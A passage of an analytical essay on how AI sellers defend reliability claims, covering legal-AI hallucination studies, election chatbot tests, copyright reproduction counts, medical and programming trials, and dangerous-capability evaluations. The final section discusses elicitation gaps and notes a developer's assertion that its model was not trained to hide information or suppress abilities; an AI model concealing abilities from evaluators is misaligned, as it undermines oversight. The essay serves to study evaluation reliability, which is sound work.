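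The explanation therefore led to a new prediction, which held for accuracy. But the explanation failed as a defense of the advertising, because the product the company itself had named hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of its competitor.

### "Based on how our customers use it"

Thomson Reuters then offered a second explanation, saying that its internal tests had shown about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". This is the right kind of reliability claim for a seller to make, because it covers a definite population, the questions that paying customers ask. Magesh and colleagues wrote their questions to resemble real research but did not sample them at random from lawyers' actual queries. If most customers ask easier questions, the product may be much more accurate in a law office than it was in the test.

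It would have to do far better, though. The tools were accurate most often on the trick questions, so those questions did not lower the score. Hallucinations were also common on general research questions, which are the ordinary use of such a product.

Some of the gap may come from how the answers were marked. If Thomson Reuters counted only false answers as inaccurate, and let refusals and unsourced answers pass, the comparable figure from the Stanford test would be 67% instead of 42%. Easier questions or more lenient markers may account for all of the remaining 23 points, but nobody outside the company can tell without knowing the questions and how the company marked the answers. The researchers complained, in a passage that LawNext quotes, that legal AI tools "report no benchmarking results at all". A company has good reason to keep its customers' questions private, since lawyers' research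 can reveal their clients' affairs, but it has less reason to withhold how many answers it marked and by what rules.

The researchers could test the first explanation by trying the product it referred to. The second implied that about nine in ten answers to a fair sample of customers' questions would be accurate, but outsiders couldn't draw that sample because only Thomson Reuters could see the questions. A series of explanations that become harder to test looks more like what Lakatos called degeneration than like progress.

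LexisNexis gave several replies in a single statement to Artificial Lawyer. It said its own analysis suggested a much lower rate of hallucination, which outsiders could not check either. It also said its advertisement meant that the product delivered "hallucination-free linked legal citations", where "linked" meant that the user could click on the reference and read it.

That reply defends the claim by narrowing it, so that wrong answers do not count against it as long as the links work. In one of the test answers, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a real case. The answer did not mention that the Missouri Supreme Court had struck down the law in that same case. The citation was free of hallucination in LexisNexis's sense, but a lawyer who relied on the answer would have given a client bad advice.

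LexisNexis also said that it had released an improved version in late April 2024 that addressed many of the problems. This was its most testable reply, and the dates support it. The researchers had finished questioning Lexis+ AI by 22 April, so the published figures describe the older version. The expanded study added only the Westlaw product and did not repeat the questions on the new Lexis+ AI, so it neither confirmed nor refuted the claimed improvement. Greg Lambert, who manages knowledge services at the law firm Jackson Walker, made a criticism that was right about the version customers had bought. He told Artificial Lawyer that vendors could no longer use "it's going to get better" as an excuse for products that made up so many results.

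All these figures are from the spring of 2024 and say little about how well the products work now.

### Chatbots and voters in 2024

In January 2024, more than 40 election officials and AI experts tested five language models on 26 questions that a voter might ask. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) reports that most of the raters judged 51% of the 130 answers inaccurate. None of the models correctly said that Texas bans voters from wearing a MAGA hat at the polls. Meta's Llama 2 said that Californians could vote by text message, which nobody in the United States can do.

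The testers queried the models through an application programming interface, or API, instead of the chatbots' websites. Developers use an API to send prompts to a model from their own software, and it let the testers put a question to all five models at once. But a company's own chatbot may add hidden instructions, a web search or a pop-up notice that API users do not get. Angwin and colleagues warned that the websites might give different answers, better or worse.

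Three companies made this point in reply. Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because Llama 2 was for developers, and the public would use Meta AI instead. Google said that its API might perform differently from its chatbot. After the test, Anthropic announced a pop-up that would send voters to a reliable website, and said that it would not appear through the API.

"Meaningless" was too strong, because developers build their own products on these models, and at the time people could use Llama 2 through chatbots such as Poe. A voter who asked one of those chatbots how to register got the kind of answer the experts had marked. But Meta's explanation was a reasonable defense of Meta AI, and anyone could check it by asking Meta AI the same questions.

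Journalists at Proof News, which had helped run the first test, did this in March by putting six of the questions to four consumer chatbots (*Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*). Meta AI answered every question with a link to a government website, and Google's Gemini told users to try a Google search. These answers weren't very informative, but they weren't wrong, so the explanation's prediction was correct for Meta and Google.

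The explanation held only in part for the other two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The chatbot versions of ChatGPT and Claude did better on some questions, and both now mentioned that Texas restricts what voters may wear. But ChatGPT still did not mention that people in Nevada can register on the day of the vote. Claude did, but linked to a Nevada website that does not exist. Neither chatbot sent the journalists to the voting website that its maker had promised to recommend. Anthropic blamed "a couple of bugs" that had delayed the change, and OpenAI did not reply.

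Six questions is a small sample, and more than the interface changed between the tests. The first test used OpenAI's GPT-4, while the second used the free ChatGPT 3.5. The companies had also received the questions a month earlier, and the failures are more telling because they had time to correct those particular answers. OpenAI had given "Where do I vote?" as an example of a question that would bring up its recommended website, but the question did not bring up that website in the test.

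### Does the interface matter?

The broader claim that a model answers differently through its API has good support. In Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI*, a reporter asked Claude whether climate change is a hoax, and it answered that there were "reasonable arguments on multiple sides" through the API but firmly rejected the idea on the website. The reporter also explains that outsiders keep using the API despite the companies' objections because it is the only practical way to ask thousands of questions and because the companies sell it as a product.

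Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues made the comparison more systematically in *Dual Standards* (2026). In October 2025, they sent 100 statements on sensitive subjects to Gemini and ChatGPT, once through the website and once through the API, with the same opening instruction. When GPT-4o judged the answers, it classed 18% of each model's website answers as withheld or toned down, compared with 9% of Gemini's API answers and 13% of ChatGPT's.

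With only 100 statements, a gap of five or even nine points could be due to chance. A separate classifier, which judged each answer by itself, rated 82% of website answers and 58% of API answers as moderated, a much larger gap. Both methods showed more moderation on the website, but their results differ too much to measure the effect precisely. The experiment also tested caution rather than accuracy, and a chatbot that is more cautious on its website can still give the wrong date for an election there.

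So a company that blames the API has a plausible general reason, but it still has to show that the interface caused the errors in question. Lipphardt and colleagues finished their 200 website prompts within a week, even though they had to type them by hand because the sites blocked their software. A company that runs both interfaces could do the same much faster.

### The same explanation in 2026

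The argument came up again before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported on a test that her nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, had commissioned. It covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were out of date or wrong on a stated fact. The testers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example by making them miss a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

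The testers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which reflect what people commonly search for, so no company could easily say that the testers had written strange prompts. A critic could still object that people write to a chatbot in fuller sentences than they type into a search box.

Anthropic instead said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test had used the API, according to NPR's November 2026 report *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the website.

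Anthropic's reply is plausible, because a language model learns from a fixed collection of text and has no later information unless someone supplies it. Anthropic (2026) explains that Claude can find current information when web search is switched on, and describes a test of more than 600 election prompts to see whether Claude would search. If the API test ran without a search, out-of-date answers are to be expected. The seven services supplied over 1.5 million citations for about 152,000 answers, so many of them were clearly searching, but the total does not show how often Claude was.

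If the missing safeguards caused the errors, Claude should have done clearly better on the website. By the nonprofit's account it did not, so this new prediction failed. This evidence is weaker than the evidence against Thomson Reuters because it depends on the word of the organisation whose test was under attack. The existing answers offer another check, since only part of the test used the API. If the explanation is right, the errors should be concentrated in that part, and either side could publish the error rates for both parts.

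A separate test makes it harder to blame the API for the whole problem. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested the versions that ordinary users get by default in September. Of the answers to general questions in English, 6% were out of date and another 6% were inaccurate. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark put Election Day on 4 November, a day late. The total of 12% is close to Gardner's 13.9%, although the questions and the mix of chatbots were different. The test shows that consumer versions made such mistakes too, but not whether Claude's rate on its website was anywhere near one in three.

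Anthropic's own figures show why the rate matters. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about half a percent of American conversations on the company's website during one week were about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the share on Election Day at more than 5% and concludes that the company's safeguards pointed people to reliable sources. That conclusion doesn't contradict the nonprofit, since an answer may give the wrong deadline and then link to the right website. Gardner's one in three is about whether Claude's answers are correct, not whether it searches or recommends a good source.

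Microsoft instead told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers, though too late for any voter who had already missed a deadline. Like LexisNexis with its new version, Microsoft was conceding the old errors and predicting that a new test would find fewer. Anyone could check that by asking the same questions again.

### When the prompt is too clever

OpenAI has used the opposite excuse, that a prompt was too good at getting text out of the model. The New York Times sued the company in December 2023 for copying its articles to build ChatGPT, and presented long passages that OpenAI's models had reproduced almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the prompts, often by including long excerpts from the articles. If a model has memorised an article, giving it the opening paragraphs is a good way to get the next ones.

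The prompt contains only the beginning of the article, so the rest must have come from the model, however artificial the prompt. OpenAI's reply therefore makes more sense as a claim about how often the models reproduce articles than as a denial that they can. If only manipulated prompts produce copies, then copies should be very rare in the conversations of people who are not looking for them.

The lawsuit has made it possible to count how often ChatGPT reproduces text word for word. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises a brief that OpenAI filed on 23 October 2026. OpenAI's expert searched a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of word-for-word reproduction, or about one in 830,000. OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found similarly tiny rates.

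The answer depends on how much copied text counts as reproduction, so a rate means little until both sides agree on what to count. Microsoft, a defendant in the same litigation, reported a much looser measure for its Copilot chatbot. *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 59,545 of 8.2 million conversations, or about one in 138, shared at least 16 words with the publishers' news content. Sixteen words can be a single quoted sentence, so many of these matches may be trivial, and Copilot is a different product.

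They must also agree on which conversations to search. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the Times and other publishers have asked the judge to punish OpenAI for deleting conversation logs. The publishers also say the company hid for two years that it had tools for finding their content in ChatGPT's outputs. If these unproven accusations are true, the count of 24 could be too low, because nobody can search a deleted conversation.

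OpenAI's explanation led to a new prediction, which was correct by OpenAI's own count. The court has not yet decided how much weight to give that count. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that both sides were still waiting for a ruling on whether the copying was fair use. Even if ChatGPT rarely reproduces articles, that would not settle the question, because the publishers' motion concerns the use of their articles in training, which happened whether or not ChatGPT ever repeated them.

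OpenAI treats ordinary users' prompts as the fair test of what ChatGPT does in its argument about copying. This standard is sensible for a public product, but it applies to mistakes too. A company that dismisses a prompt as too clever because no ordinary user would write it cannot consistently blame mistakes on poor prompts that ordinary users write every day.

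## If ordinary users prompt badly, is the product still reliable?

A product can be unreliable even if the company is right that its customers prompt badly. If the seller of the lease program advertised it to office staff, the claim of reliability covered their vague requests too, so showing that those requests caused all nine bad summaries would not defend it.

A model can perform differently with the best available prompt, with trained users' prompts, and with ordinary users' prompts, and these results are easy to confuse. The lease program might include the termination clause in 99 of 100 summaries when the seller's engineers write the prompts, in 95 when a trained paralegal does, and in 78 when office staff do. The engineers' figure supports a claim about capability, while the other two support claims about reliability for different groups of users. A seller therefore cannot use the paralegal's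 figure to answer a complaint from the office staff. Experiments in medicine and programming show how large these differences can be.

### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

Many people already use chatbots when deciding whether to see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll by the health policy organisation KFF in which 32% of American adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

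*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ordinary people handle medical scenarios with a language model's help. Three doctors wrote ten short scenarios about everyday illness and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions each scenario could indicate. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant read up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice.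 Each group gave 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%.

The scoring may exaggerate the first of these gaps, because participants needed to name only one correct condition, which favors longer lists, and they listed just 1.33 conditions on average. But the control group was scored the same way, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots. The groups did not differ significantly on the course of action.

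The control group's results are the most relevant to the excuse that users prompt badly. Its members came from the same population and had no more medical training, yet they did at least as well without a chatbot as the other participants did with one. Even if a company were right that the public does not know how to question its model, the public would still have gained nothing from using it.

### Where the information was lost

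The transcripts partly support the excuse. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed. Seven of those 16 mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Several participants mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be due to stress, which left the model little room to suggest anything else.

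But incomplete questions explain only part of the loss. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations. That is well below 95%, and some of the difference must come from what participants left out. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, so in at least about half of the conversations where the model mentioned one, the participant's answer did not include any. A better question would not have helped those people much, because the model had already given them a correct suggestion. The models offered 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones, which made up 38.7% of the conditions they chose.

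Some of the errors had nothing to do with the participants. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended part of an American telephone number and then the Australian emergency number to somebody in Britain.

Bean and colleagues also point out that patients often don't know which symptoms are important, which is why doctors interview them. A patient who leaves out a crucial detail has not misused the doctor. If a company offers a chatbot as a first point of contact for sick people, the chatbot should draw out those details too.

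Having another language model play the patient would cost a seller less than testing real people, but in the study it was a poor guide to real people's results. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, more often than real ones did, and their scores showed no relationship to which scenarios real people found hard. Exam questions were no better as a guide. Models scored above 80% on licensing questions about some of the conditions, while people using those models scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

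### Would newer models do better?

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so the objection that its models are out of date is correct. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical tests but doubt that users would benefit. Their figures support that doubt for naming conditions, because the models alone already succeeded 95% of the time and more medical knowledge could add at most five points. A newer model would instead have to ask better questions and give clearer advice. The models had much more room to improve at choosing the course of action. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases and found no overall improvement in the newer ones, but those models are now old as well.

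In a more recent test, from July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues sent scripted messages from four imaginary patients to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). One script opened with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and only later revealed that the patient had diabetes and had skipped insulin, a combination that can be fatal. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. In the food-poisoning case, none of the three models asked about long-term illness or regular medication.

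The researchers then added a short hidden instruction, of the kind an operator can write, telling the model to ask the most important questions before giving advice. With it, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice too early. The patients' messages were the same, so the prompt was to blame for this fault, but the part that needed changing was the operator's. Still, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication in its first reply. With only four cases, each run once per model, the experiment shows that a design change can alter this behavior, but not how often real patients would benefit. Even without the instruction, the models corrected the patient's dangerous plan, such as going to sleep, in 8 of 9 cases, so they were less careless than the count of early advice suggests.

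Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five newer models with both that study's rigid question format and natural messages from patients. It found that the format itself affected the failure rate, though natural wording did not fully fix the problem.

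Products built for the purpose may do better than general chatbots. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which patients were less uncertain and used health services more appropriately after using one such platform. In Google Research's *SymptomAI*, 13,917 people were randomly assigned to describe their symptoms to one of five AI agents, which differed in how freely they conducted the interview. That design treats the quality of the interview as the developer's responsibility. However, it compares one agent with another, and neither study repeats the Oxford comparison between people with a current general chatbot and people without one.

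### Does training help?

People with medical training seem to get more from the same kind of model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases of diseases such as lupus. Those who could use a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who could not. The students had been trained in medicine rather than prompting, and could probably tell which symptoms to report and which suggestions to take seriously. The Oxford participants had trouble with both.

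The benefit was harder to find among working clinicians. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients with or without a language model's help. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Failures were rare in both groups, so there was little room for improvement. A company that quoted the students' result to sell its software to clinics would make the same mistake as one that quoted the model's exam score to the public.

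### Programmers who were slower with AI

Experienced programmers should be among the people most able to use AI tools properly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The researchers decided at random, with even odds, whether the programmers could use AI for each task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in language model, and the best models of early 2025.

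The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. These expert users were sincerely wrong even about whether AI saved them time, which should worry a seller who relies on satisfied customers as evidence of reliability.

Becker and colleagues found little sign that these programmers slowed down because they lacked skill with the tools. There was independent reason to suspect inexperience, since only 44% of them had used Cursor before, although 93% had used language models and METR gave everyone basic training. If inexperience were the cause, more experienced users should have lost less time. But programmers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as those who did not. Leaving out each person's first tasks with AI, up to eight of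 them, made no meaningful difference, and the slowdown did not shrink noticeably over the first 50 hours of use.

One programmer with more than 50 hours of experience did seem to work about 25% faster with AI, which believers in the tools could take as a sign that expertise helps. After the paper appeared, a second programmer, who had been slower with AI, told METR that the original survey was wrong and that they had had more than 100 hours of experience before the trial began. Counting both programmers reduced the apparent speedup among highly experienced users from about 25% to about zero. Two people are too few to show that long practice is useless, but the correction removed the one piece of evidence that it helped.

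Becker and colleagues concluded that the programmers were not below average at using AI, but did not claim that they used it as well as possible. Cursor normally has the model generate only a few thousand tokens, and a scaffold that let it generate many more might have produced better code. The trial does not refute that claim about capability. For a seller whose customers are experienced programmers, what matters is what such people achieve with the product as it comes. The programmers in the trial, using it in early 2025 on projects they knew very well, worked more slowly with AI than without it.

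The programmers were working on projects they knew well. The slowdown was greater on tasks they found familiar, and several said that AI helped most when they were doing something new. The result is therefore weak evidence about beginners or people starting a project from scratch.

### METR's second attempt

METR began another experiment with newer tools in August 2025. It included ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took an estimated 4% less, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more.

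METR believes the true gain was probably larger, because people had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers kept some tasks out of the experiment so that they would not risk having to do those tasks unaided. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from joining. It called the data "very weak evidence" about the size of the change. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, made deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks and people and estimated a speedup of about 20%.

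The returning programmers had better tools as well as more practice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of skill from that of the tools. The intervals are also too wide to show that they did better than the newcomers. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the first trial gave more of the credit to the models, writing that later ones could do far more with less guidance. If he is right, the skill a user needs depends partly on the product, and a company can reduce it.

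Programmers have since come to rely much more on AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that AI generates 75% of new code at Google, with engineers approving it, so the 19% slowdown can't be assumed to hold for current tools. The same review describes records from 22,000 programmers up to May 2026, in which individual gains lasted, but code review time, bugs per programmer and incidents per change grew several times faster than those gains. It should therefore be clear whether a claim about what trained users achieve includes the work that other people do afterwards.

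### The case for expecting effort

It is unreasonable to expect every product to work for people who make no effort. Pilots, surgeons and violinists train for years, and nobody calls a violin unreliable because a beginner can't play it. Chatbot users can also follow up on a poor first reply, so it may be unfair to judge a chatbot by that reply alone.

Mike Caulfield, who writes about how to check information online, makes the best argument of this kind. *Is the LLM response wrong* (Willison, 2025) describes Caulfield's example of a photograph shared as a picture of the wartime pilot Shirley Slade. Google's AI search usually handled it correctly but sometimes repeated the false story. Caulfield then used what he calls a sorting prompt, asking for the evidence for and against its being a real photo of her. The reply covered both sides and concluded that it was fake. A second search for evidence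 was a sensible remedy because the first answer had summarised websites, some of which were wrong.

In his newsletter, *The End(s) of Argument*, Caulfield denies that users need to know the right answer before they ask a follow-up. His sorting prompts support this because they are neutral enough to follow any reply, which helps answer the objection that people will only ask again if they already suspect the answer. But the follow-up that comes naturally to most people may not be the right one. In a small test, Caulfield found that "Are you sure?" works badly.

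Following up has to be judged on right answers as well as wrong ones, because it can introduce errors. In two of the 30 Oxford conversations, the model first responded correctly, then added incorrect responses after the participant gave more details. In others, participants steered the conversation away from a mistake. A seller who recommends following up should count how many errors it corrects and how many it introduces.

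If the follow-up does correct far more errors than it introduces, the company could have its software ask it automatically before the user reads anything, since the same few words work after almost any answer. Caulfield himself says platforms should do more to nudge people towards such follow-ups. His argument is good advice for users, but it gives a company little excuse for leaving the step out.

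### Use error in medical devices

Regulators of medical devices have dealt with this problem for decades, because a nurse who misreads a pump's display can kill a patient even if the pump works perfectly. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) calls such a mistake a use error. A use error occurs when the user does something the manufacturer did not expect, or fails to do something it did expect, and this causes or could cause harm that is not the fault of the device alone. The FDA separates this from abnormal use, which means sabotage, recklessness or deliberate violation that no reasonable design could prevent.

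Under these definitions, most bad prompts would be use errors if they led to harm. Typing "Summarise this lease", for example, is not reckless. The FDA expects manufacturers to anticipate such errors, including inappropriate but predictable uses, and to address them in a set order of preference. The best remedy is to change the design so the error can't happen, for example with a connector that fits only the right tube. The next best is a safeguard such as an alarm. Warnings, manuals and training come last, because users forget what they learned and may not have the manual at hand.

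The FDA also advises manufacturers to test a device with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, to treat professionals and the general public as separate groups, and normally to exclude their own employees. Participants may have the instructions if real users would, but nobody should tell them to read them. The number of attempts should match real use. For a defibrillator that a bystander might use in an emergency, the FDA recommends a single session per person, since a second try would be irrelevant. By that standard, a chatbot that a frightened person consults once should pass on the first conversation, while tests of a program that a paralegal uses every day could fairly allow some practice.

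These tests are good at finding design faults but poor at measuring error rates. Even if all 15 people use a device without error, the true error rate could be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. The guidance is not legally binding, but the FDA still builds on the approach. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* that the agency issued final recommendations in May 2026 on what evidence of this kind manufacturers should submit.

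Unlike a pump, a chatbot can be asked anything, so its designers can't foresee every request. They can still expect customers to be brief, leave things out and misspell words, and they can have the program ask for clarification when a request is too vague to answer safely.

### When "you used it wrongly" is a fair reply

This reply is fair only if the seller explained before the sale how to use the product correctly and who it works for. The lease seller could say that the program is for paralegals who have taken a two-hour course, and that they must list the clauses they care about. The seller could add that when 20 such paralegals tried it on new leases, 97% of the summaries contained every listed clause. If a receptionist then types three words and gets a poor summary, the seller can fairly say that the program was not meant for that. If a trained paralegal lists the termination clause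 and the summary omits it, the failure counts against the 97% claim.

Users have to be able to follow the instructions without seeing the result. Anyone can read a request and check whether it follows "List the clauses you need," but if the instruction is "Write a clear prompt," the seller can decide after each failure that the prompt was unclear. The seller also has to make sure the instructions reach the people who will use the program, and can't leave them in a manual while advertising that no training is necessary.

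A seller who wants to sell to everyone has to report how the program performs when ordinary staff use it as they please, including those who skip the instructions, and has to count their vague requests in the total. If the resulting figure is too low, the seller can restrict the claim to trained users or add a box to the program where users enter which clauses matter.

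## Can a safety test show that a model lacks a dangerous ability?

Safety testers usually hope to report that a model cannot do something, while sellers promise that it can. The large AI developers have published safety plans that depend on the testers' reports. Under these plans, a developer should add safeguards or withhold a new model if tests show that it could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon; otherwise, the developer can release it.

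### From failed tasks to a missing ability

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Testers work out how a model might cause harm and design proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the harmful ones. For example, a practice break-in on the testers' own computers stands in for an attack on a hospital. The testers then try to get the model to do them, and the developer takes precautions if it succeeds. Somebody also has to set a threshold for success beforehand, such as five completed break-ins out of fifty.

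If the model stays below the threshold, the argument that it lacks the ability goes like this:

If the model could do the harmful task, it could do the proxy tasks.

If it could do the proxy tasks, and the elicitation was adequate, it would have reached the threshold.

It did not reach the threshold.

Therefore, if the elicitation was adequate, the model cannot do the harmful task.

The conclusion still depends on the adequacy assumption, although people who quote the result can easily leave it out. The argument also assumes that anyone who can do the harmful task can also do the proxy tasks, which is false if there is another way to do the harmful task. A model might fail all fifty practice break-ins and still write a message that persuades an employee to give away a password. Barnett and Thiergart add that the testers must first have thought of every important kind of harm.

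Doubts about these assumptions add up. Suppose the safety group thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has the dangerous skill. It is 90% sure that it considered the right kinds of attack, 90% sure that the practice break-ins are good proxies, and 80% sure that the elicitation was adequate. If these assumptions are independent, and the test misses a dangerous model whenever any of them is false, it has a 65% chance of detecting a dangerous model. Finding nothing then lowers the probability that the model has the skill from 10% to 3.8%. With perfect elicitation it would fall to 2.1%, so more than half of the remaining doubt comes from the other two assumptions.

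Developers also use tests to predict what their next model will be able to do. They look for precursor abilities, simpler skills that ought to appear before the dangerous one, and plan to stop training when they find them. This also assumes that the precursor will appear early enough to warn them. Weak elicitation is more harmful here, because a developer who misses the precursor may go on to train the dangerous model.

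### When better elicitation changed the score

The adequacy assumption has sometimes been badly wrong. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 tests, among other things, whether a model can find and exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of programming error. In the original results, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that after Google's Project Naptime gave the same model a better scaffold, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

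Suppose a developer had set its threshold at 50%. Better tools would have taken the model past that threshold, even though the original score of 5% looks comfortably below it.

This doesn't mean that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous, because CyberSecEval 2 uses isolated pieces of code, and real software is much larger and messier. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, also warn against crediting the model with what its scaffold contributes. That is a good reason to report their contributions separately, but the distinction does little to protect a possible victim, since a criminal can use a scaffold too.

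Scores on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles at roughly high-school level, rose in a similar way. During 2024, successive teams reported 29%, 72% and 95%, the last from Palisade Research. Anyone who took the 29% as the limit of what language models could do would have been wrong within the year. But the teams did not all use the same model, so better models may explain some of the rise, and these figures are weaker evidence of an elicitation gap than Naptime's.

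In 2024 METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models, on tasks that involved working independently and doing AI research. The models did no better than the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". It based this on specific evidence, not on the general possibility that more effort might help. The models seemed good at reasoning and planning, a little work on the scaffold had raised their performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. The models' scores were also still rising when METR's access ended.

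Large gaps still turn up in 2026, at least on tests of general ability. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test from the ARC reasoning series on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official scaffold. That scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its older actions too. When testers kept the reasoning and condensed the older material, the score rose to 38.3% and the model produced a sixth as much text. Riegler and colleagues cite a comparison in which one frontier model passed between 20% and 80% of 89 computing tasks, depending on the scaffold.

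A bigger budget doesn't necessarily fix the problem, because models may not use it. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a limited number of scores from a hidden judge and asked them to work out what the judge liked. The agents generally improved when they could get more scores, but by default they did not make full use of their budget. Claude Fable 5 beat every other model on the smaller budgets but did no better on the largest one, where it roughly matched the older Opus 4.6. According to a notice on Backlist, the same research group also found that simple changes to the prompt or scaffold can roughly double agents' performance by getting them to use more of their resources.

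Researchers rarely write up a new scaffold that made no difference, so published cases show how large an elicitation gap can be but are a poor guide to its usual size.

### How hard testers say they tried

In its guidelines on how much elicitation a test needs, METR (2024) recommended that testers give the model at least basic further training in following instructions and using tools, the best scaffold available, and ideally as much elicitation as possible. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". So even testers who followed them could not be sure they had done enough elicitation.

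Developers describe their own testing efforts in system cards, which they publish along with a model. OpenAI said in its 2024 card for o1 that it had used a simple scaffold for some tests of independent work, and acknowledged that better scaffolding or further training would probably raise the scores. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, called their findings on o1 preliminary and partial, and said that nobody should take them as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate for release.

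Caveats like these are honest, but a reader can't tell from them how much to add to the score. "Better scaffolding would probably help" is true whether it would raise a model's score by one point or from 5% to 71%.

METR was more explicit when it later assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. It listed the main assumptions behind its conclusion and what OpenAI had said about each. For example, OpenAI asserted that it had not trained the model in a way that would encourage it to hide relevant information, or artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. Outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for this, but they at least know which assertions the result depends on.

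In the same assessment, METR treated its estimates from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as rough upper bounds on what the model could do in the real world. It had found that agents improve fairly smoothly and rarely do as well in real situations as on benchmarks. Weak elicitation makes a score too low, but tidy, well-defined tasks can make it too high, and it isn't obvious in advance which error is larger. METR's judgment relies on experience with earlier models, so it could be wrong about a model that breaks the pattern.

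### When a failed test does limit the risk

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, the safety researcher Clymer works through the assumptions needed for a test to put an upper limit on risk. The testers always stand in for whoever or whatever poses the real threat, so the limit holds only if they are at least as good at bringing out the ability as that threat would be.

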